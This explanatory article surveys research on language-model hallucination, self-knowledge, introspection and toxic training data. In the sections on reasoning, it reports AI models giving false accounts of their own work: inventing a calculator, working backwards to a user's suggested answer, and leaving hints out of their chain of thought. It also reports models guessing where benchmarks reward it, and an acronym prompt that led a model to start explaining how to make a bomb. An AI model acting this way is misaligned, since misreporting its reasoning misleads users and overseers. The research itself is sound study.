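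Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, matter because they indicate how many other facts never appeared at all. A model might remember every singleton and still get the missing facts wrong. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from the observation that nothing in training depends on the answer to a question the data never answered. One can therefore imagine drawing that answer at random after training has finished, and no learning method can then do better than chance on it.

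Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. A model that matches its data learns how often people decline to answer a certain kind of question. But people who wrote "I don't know" did so because they didn't know the answer themselves, while the model needs to learn to decline when the answer was missing from its own training data.

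The bound is close to zero for grammar because grammar follows patterns. A model that has read millions of correctly spelled greetings gives "Greatings" a tiny probability, so it makes almost no mistakes in the Is-It-Valid test, and the bound is only twice that error rate. The bound is also close to zero for national capitals, but there the reason is that each capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell an animal's birthday from a photograph, however many photographs it is trained on.

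Models make some errors even when their training data contained the information needed to avoid them. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The correct answer is 1, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out in its chain of thought and gets the right answer. Models are also notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though publications tend to appear on many pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do. That is plausible, but it means that the singleton rate doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

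Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in small controlled simulations. As they raised the share of facts that appeared once, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about zero. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Both results fit the theorem, although the datasets had only a few thousand examples, far fewer than training data drawn from the web.

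### Is hallucination inevitable?

In 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued that hallucination is inevitable in language models. They used a standard technique from the theory of computation to show that, for any list of language models, someone could define a set of questions and correct answers on which every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, gives a simple counterexample. A program that combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never hallucinates. This doesn't really conflict with Xu's proof that every model will fail to answer some questions correctly, because a model can fail by declining to answer instead of stating a falsehood. But the program would be nearly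 useless as a chatbot. People want a model that answers a huge range of questions and still declines when it should, and neither argument settles how close a model can get to that.

The theorem doesn't apply to uncalibrated models, but giving up calibration may not stop a model from hallucinating. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The paper assumes that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data won't prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating.

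The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for "347 × 28 = 9,716", which a model that has learned to multiply can write correctly without ever having read it. The theorem's limit therefore applies to arbitrary facts but not to answers a model can work out. The theorem also doesn't rule out abstaining, because "I don't know" almost certainly appears in the training text.

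People in this debate confuse two meanings of calibration. In the theorem, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often texts occur in the training data. In ordinary use, a model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A good assistant should be badly calibrated in the first sense, because it should decline to answer many questions that people in its training data would have answered, but it can still be well calibrated in the second. The two senses nearly coincide on multiple-choice questions, where the only possible replies are A, B, C and D. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on such questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce in the preprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to base models and may not apply to the assistants that people use.

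### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and researchers have many methods that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think developers adopt too few of them because of how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A vague but honest reply such as "sometime in autumn" also gets zero, while "September 30" might get a point.

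Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to score replies on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a hallucination can still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

The effect shows up in two of OpenAI's models. Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican general was vice president. On accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank higher, with 20.6% correct to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions.

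A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs L points, a guess is worth

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, with L = 3 it is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. At L = 3, a model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and a model that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2.

Negative marking is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, a correct answer might earn one point, an error might lose three and "I don't know" might score zero. Without that information, the question doesn't specify how much caution is appropriate, and the right amount depends on how much harm an error could do. Getting the capacity of a lift wrong could do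 much more harm than getting an acronym wrong. Kalai and colleagues also want these rubrics in the main benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests have rarely had much influence on how developers rank models.

Instructions can strongly affect whether a model abstains. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

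### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four models to see which scoring systems would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the results when the prompt contained no scoring rule. I calculated each model's error rate by subtracting its score under a one-point penalty from its accuracy.

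| Model | Correct, normally | Correct, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about a third of Claude's errors and about two thirds of the other three models' errors. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer trying to rise in an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

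With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty from 0 to 9. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55. The rubric alone raised Grok 4's score at that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22, as much as the check had done, but barely changed Gemini's. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 even though the prompt stated the stakes, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

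The improvement at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence for the remedy because it came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless at that setting, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The comparison between models is also loose, since each ran on its default settings, and SimpleQA covers only short questions with one right answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers.

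More importantly, the experiment didn't train any models. It shows that open rubrics would reward a developer for using this check, but it doesn't show whether developers would respond or whether the caution would carry over to ordinary conversations.

### How much do the benchmarks explain?

OpenAI concedes in its account that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations. They influence models indirectly, because people use scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. This makes their influence hard to measure, and the theory doesn't show how large it is.

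*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument that tests reward guessing applies more strongly to multiple-choice questions than to open ones. Guessing blindly among four options scores an average of 25 points per 100 questions, while guessing blindly at birthdays scores 0.27. On open questions, the incentive to guess is substantial only when the model has some idea of the answer. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, OpenAI's o4-mini answered about 61 more of every 100 SimpleQA questions than GPT-5-mini and got fewer than 5 more right. Those few points may still decide a ranking, but developers who care about users have an obvious reason to give them up, since the rest of the additional answers were wrong.

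The same paper argues that better benchmarks can't replace training for honesty. Benchmarks affect which models look good at release, but a model learns to abstain only if something in its training rewards abstention. Reinforcement learning that gives a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise has the same flaw as the benchmarks, and it directly changes the model's parameters.

Experiments on training rewards are the best support for the incentive explanation. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people, places and works, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Most of these were questions it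 would otherwise have got wrong. Because a model could earn full marks by never answering, the training also penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a moderate penalty, it stayed as accurate as before when it had to answer.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without badly damaging performance, and that larger models handled these rewards better than small ones. These results suggest that models can often detect when they are likely to be wrong (some of the evidence comes from signals inside the network), but that standard rewards do not encourage them to act on this.

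The confident tone has other sources besides scoring. Training on human ratings can increase overconfident wording, according to research that *I-CALM* (2026) reviews. Pretraining contributes too, because reference works and obituaries state dates without hedging, and a model that imitates them will state a made-up date the same way.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two sides of the debate, arguing that theoretical limits and flawed training data guarantee some hallucination and that bad incentives increase it. "Guarantee" is too strong for a model that can always decline to answer, but the account seems about right for current models. Developers can most easily address the increase caused by bad incentives.

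### Errors copied from people

The theorems assume that the training data contain no errors, but the web does contain errors. Unlike a birthday that appears only once, a popular myth appears on thousands of pages, so a model learns it thoroughly and may reproduce it with high probability.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure this. Its questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Among the models they tested, the largest were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if models that predict human writing better also predict human mistakes better. These models had learned mainly by predicting text. Post-training has since reduced errors of this kind, as Kalai and colleagues note in their preprint, partly because raters and developers already know that the popular answer is wrong. Researchers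 still use the test, though often for other purposes. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), for example, uses the multiple-choice version because a program can mark the answers easily.

Models can also copy errors from the documents they retrieve. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated summary above the search results, advised a user to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. People soon traced the advice to an eleven-year-old joke in a Reddit comment. Google said the feature had drawn on sarcastic posts from discussion forums.

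The model got the joke through retrieval, so we can learn little from the glue advice about what it had memorised. One common definition counts a statement as a hallucination only if nothing in the training data or the prompt supports it, and by that definition the glue advice wasn't one. Neither removing jokes from the training data nor rewarding the model for abstaining when unsure of a remembered fact would have prevented the error. The system needed to recognise that the comment was a joke, or to give less weight to a single anonymous post. Search is still a good way to supply missing facts, such as an obscure birthday, but the answer then depends on the quality of the retrieved page.

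### Where models stand in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers. A model that gets as many questions wrong as right scores zero. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, reported that only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but GPT-5 got about 49% of the questions wrong and Grok 4 about 39%.

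The company revised the test in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three figures for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that it answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it measures how often a model states a falsehood when it fails to give the right answer. It isn't the share of all answers that are false, although people often read it that way.

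At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22 questions in every 100 wrongly. It still guessed wrongly on about 22 of the 32 questions it didn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that, per 100 questions, it got about 59 right and between 4 and 5 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 37 or so. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, about 68 per 100, but nearly five times as many false ones, about 22. Fable would score higher than Carbon if errors carried no penalty, but under the three-point penalty from earlier, it would score about 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 points per 100 questions and Carbon about 45.

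Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right. The hallucination rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but by this measure that was Argon. The article also took the top net score of 54 as a sign that the best models are far from consistently reliable. That may be true, but the test is meant to be hard, and the October revision removed the questions that had become too easy. Because the questions are obscure, the score doesn't measure how often a model is wrong about the things people usually ask.

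Most models score lower on the new version of the test than on the old one because the revision made it harder, so the rise in the top scores probably understates progress since 2025. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis already lists a successor to Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2, as a November release.

Kalai and colleagues complained that hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards, but this has begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's main index, so developers who want to rank high on it now have some reason to train their models to abstain. Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine benchmarks that had given no credit for "I don't know", but a separate Artificial Analysis index includes multiple-choice questions from it with an added option to decline.

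## Can a model tell when it is guessing, and how it reached its answer?

Tests that reward "I don't know" only help if the model has some internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it would have to guess at. There is good evidence that many models have such a signal, although it is often weak, and models often answer even when it indicates a guess. The evidence that a model can explain how it reached an answer is much poorer.

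### Confidence and repeated answers

One way to test whether a model can tell when it is guessing is to ask it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. The probability the model assigned to "true" was a fair guide to how often its answers were right, and larger models did better. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

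Another way is to ask the same question several times. A model that has learned a date tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing tends to give different ones. The two-answer check in the SimpleQA experiment relied on this. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is a more thorough version. A program samples several answers, uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and, in the simplest form of the method, computes

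H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i.

Suppose ten answers about Australia's capital all have different wording ("Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra") but name the same city. The program groups answers by meaning, so it finds one group and an entropy of 0. Grouping them by wording would give ten groups and an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30. Now suppose ten answers about an obscure official's birthday give 3 March four times, 12 June three times, 9 October twice and 30 January once. The entropy is about 1.28, and the program can flag the answer as a probable guess.

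Ten answers of "Sydney" would also have an entropy of 0. Semantic entropy detects errors that change from one attempt to the next, so it misses myths and other errors the model has learned to repeat consistently. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions that had no answer or whose answer was missing from the passage supplied. They measured AUROC, here the probability that a method ranks a random unanswerable question as riskier than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.42 and 0.60 on ten open models. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch arbitrary answers, but a model can misread a passage the same way every time.

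### Familiar names

Researchers can also look for the signal inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model, because the second network's 30 million features are easier to link to concepts than the model's own neurons. They used this network to map which features influenced an answer, then tested the map by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

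In one test, the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name. When it continued plain text, as a base model does, it said he played pickleball. When it responded as an assistant, it apologised and declined to answer. The map showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features linked to Jordan activated a group of "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

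The interventions mostly fit this account. Activating the known-entity features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it write "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

But a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined once the researchers suppressed them enough. It declined without any intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. This suggests that some of the invented references the singleton rate can't account for arise when the author's name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal but the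 model can't recall a title.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activity down into features. Some of these features indicated whether the model recognised an athlete or a film. Changing them could make the chat model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had learned its features from the base model, so post-training seems to have reused a mechanism that pretraining had produced.

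The circuit in Haiku is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their natural levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes.

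### Neurons that predict a false answer

Mapping a signal on a few questions can show how it works but not how often it is right. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in six open models whose activity predicts a hallucination. They sampled several answers to each trivia question, marked them right or wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer itself. They then trained a simple classifier that had to ignore nearly all the neurons. The ones it relied on to predict a false answer, which they call H-Neurons, made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the total.

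The table shows how often the classifier was right, compared with a classifier that used the same number of neurons picked at random. The last two columns are for questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap".

| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
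| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The classifier learned only from trivia, so its results on other questions show how far the signal transfers. On biomedical questions it was right between 66% and 76% of the time. On questions about invented things it did very well in three of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than a classifier using random neurons. Even on trivia it was wrong on about one in four or five answers, so it is accurate enough for a warning label but not for much more.

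The neurons' function is less certain than their ability to predict hallucinations. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by up to three, the models generally became more willing to accept a false premise (such as cats having feathers), to drop a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Reducing the activity generally had the opposite effect, although some models' behaviour fluctuated as it was reduced. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when this makes the answer less true or safe. If so, the classifier may detect pressure to answer more than it detects missing knowledge. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, before any training as an assistant, so this pressure can't come entirely from human ratings.

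### Why models answer anyway

If the network carries a warning, why doesn't the model act on it? Nguyen and colleagues studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the information needed. Just before the model wrote its first token, they computed

Δ = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an "I don't know"

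A positive Δ means that the model is more likely to start an answer than an admission. On one unanswerable question, one Qwen model had a Δ of 3.25, so the start of an answer was e³·²⁵ ≈ 26 times as probable as the start of an admission. About 98% of the time, the sign of Δ matched what the models then wrote.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions (average AUROC 0.81), so information about which questions had no answer had reached the end of the network. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues call this a gap between representation and behaviour, and describe this kind of hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

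To find where the decision to answer or abstain happens, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each layer that processes tokens one at a time. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then repeated the training twice, once while pushing every gate open and once while pushing every gate shut. They classed components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close as promoting an answer, and those whose gates stayed shut under pressure to open as promoting abstention. Together, the two groups made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. The components that promote an answer tended to come earlier in the network. Even when a model ended up abstaining, Δ generally rose through the first 80% of the network and fell only near the end, so the push toward abstaining often came too late or was too weak.

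Moderately strengthening the components that promote abstention cut wrongly attempted answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrongly declined ones from 32% to about 42%. The components' labels are also only approximate. Switching off those labelled as promoting answering made the models answer more often, flipping far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%). It also made answerable and unanswerable questions harder to tell apart, so those components seem to carry much of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of question.

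A small classifier trained on these components made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ. Wrongly declined questions fell from 32% to about 13%. Without further training, it also beat Δ on two new datasets in all twelve models tested on them, by about 7 percentage points on average. This is the best evidence so far that the signal transfers, at least between collections of unanswerable questions. The study didn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have answers, such as when someone was born.

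### Does the signal come from the model or the question?

Most of these studies rely on a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activity. But that activity also reflects the question. A probe could learn to spot clues such as the odd name of a made-up medicine, or the year in a question about next year's election, without detecting anything about what the model knows. In the table above, using random neurons already gave 81% accuracy on invented things in Mistral 7B. The main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't include a classifier that uses only the question's wording, so we don't know how much of their signal such a classifier would find.

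Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give an example from a neighbouring field. They trained a probe on the activity of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using 750 questions from three datasets, each meant to test a different kind of reasoning. The probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they removed whatever could be predicted from the dataset, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance was 33.3%.

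The conclusion that the probe detected only format is too strong. Each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing everything that identifies the dataset also removes everything that identifies the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did reason differently on each dataset. The experiment does show that a perfect score from such a design is not evidence about reasoning. The same is true of a perfect score from a hallucination probe whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources.

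*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applies a better control to factual questions. It tests three small models and compares each probe with classifiers that see only features of the question, such as its words, its length and the year it mentions. The main test has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, including some about obscure older facts, so that a probe can't succeed just by telling old facts from new ones.

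On this test, a probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat the best question-only classifier by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A probe for whether the model would decline or give a false answer had a margin of 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. So Qwen's network activity indicated when it was about to decline, but hardly whether it was about to be right. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It never declined an obscure question about the past, although it got two thirds of them wrong.

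On PopQA, Llama's probe for correct answers beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen's. When Kazei trained the probes on one of three sets of questions and tested them on another, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The Qwen and Gemma probes did slightly worse than that guess on average. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model did hardly better than the small one. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from post-training, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they had been answering confidently and wrongly. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

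Kazei also tried to turn false answers into refusals by pushing the network's activity in the direction associated with declining. A strong push made Qwen open 97% of its replies with words like "As of", the usual start of its refusals, but it declined only 30% of the time and otherwise finished the sentence with a claim. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, while the facts come from elsewhere in the network, so suppressing a refusal seldom yields a correct answer.

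Qwen seems to attempt an answer by default, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, so Haiku's circuit may not exist in every model. Kazei's results are also limited, because none of the models has more than 4 billion parameters, and an automated check flagged 22 of the 400 recent questions for a wrong reference answer or a false premise.

### Explaining an answer

Even a model that can detect a guess may be unable to describe how it works out an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, the map showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Combining them gave 95.

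When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model's answer was right, and the method it described would have produced it, but the model had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add because adding improves its predictions, and separately learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations. People's explanations of their own behaviour can be wrong for similar reasons. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often make up plausible ones without noticing.

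A chain of thought could be more informative, because the model writes it before the answer and can use what it has written. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which the writing clearly mattered. They asked Haiku to put together the first letters of the words in "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make what they spelled. The features for the separate letters each contributed to the output, but the model did not combine them into the idea of a bomb until it had written the word. It began to comply, and stopped to refuse only at the start of the next sentence.

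That a chain of thought can do work doesn't mean that it always describes the work accurately. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains from Haiku:

- In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the map showed it really computing the root of 64.
- In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the map showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true.
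- In the third, the prompt included the same cosine and a user's claim to have worked out that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the third chain changed to reach the new one, but the square root stayed correct.

These three examples were hand-picked, and the method can miss calculations, so they don't show how common unfaithful reasoning is. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test that didn't use maps. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from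 early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Leaving out the hint shows only that the model's account is incomplete. The other steps may still have helped to produce the answer, particularly in long problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

### Reporting an internal state

The addition case shows that a model's account of itself can be wrong. To test whether a correct account is based on what is happening inside the model, researchers need to know what is happening there before they ask. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added that pattern to Claude's network during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the most successful model, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. The models almost never reported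 an injected thought when he had injected nothing.

Twenty per cent is low but hard to explain as luck, since the model had to name the right concept out of a huge number of possibilities. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald later argued that models detect that something is unusual but cannot identify what it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect the tampering. Each of Lindsey's trials was either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by noticing anything odd, even if it could not tell that someone had tampered with its activity.

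Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject but the network was left unaltered. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, because outsiders have no access to Claude's internals. Both models reproduced Lindsey's result when the choice was between an injected thought and none, but they also reported many of the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose neither. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test doesn't prove that models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't. Claude never took the new test and may do better than the open models did.

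Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own internal activity. A classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model or better, so the model could have predicted the labels without using its internal activity. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if the model had always given the most common label.

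The dispute is partly about what introspection means. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if it reports a fact about itself that another model couldn't work out from the first model's training data. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same information did, although it struggled with long outputs, such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave, and acquire it without special training.

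Singh and colleagues accept that a result like Binder's shows access to something an outsider lacks, but they don't think this is enough to call it introspection. A model could predict its own answer by starting to work it out, without representing anything about its own processing. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network gets too large. The message would be reliable, but the program would not be monitoring the network's thoughts.

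Reliability may be enough for a user deciding whether to believe a model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model correctly inferring its own temperature setting as a minimal example of introspection, but not a model describing the "creative process" behind its own writing. If the model infers the setting from how odd its own sentences are, though, a reader could do the same.

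In the most promising result for explanations, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using weights that set how much each feature of an option should count. The weights were random, so they couldn't be guessed from how people usually choose, but the models could still report them accurately. The models may have been recalling something stored in training instead of observing themselves decide, but their reports were true, unlike Haiku's account of how it adds.

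## Why does a model trained on web text produce toxic language?

A language model learns to produce toxic language from examples that people wrote in its training data, whereas it can invent a false birthday that appears nowhere in that data. Researchers call language toxic if it is abusive, hateful or threatening, and they usually measure toxicity with an automatic classifier.

### Toxic pages in the training data

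In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how much of GPT-2's training data was toxic. They scored two collections of about 8 million documents each: WebText, the Reddit-linked pages OpenAI had used, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. The scores came from Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

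By this measure, 4.3% of WebText was toxic, or roughly 340,000 documents, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText. An earlier study had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of online content was abusive, so Reddit's votes had not kept toxic text out. OpenAI had also blocked links from a list of offensive subreddits (Reddit forums) when it built WebText, yet WebText had the higher share. The two collections cover different periods, so this doesn't prove that the blocklist did nothing.

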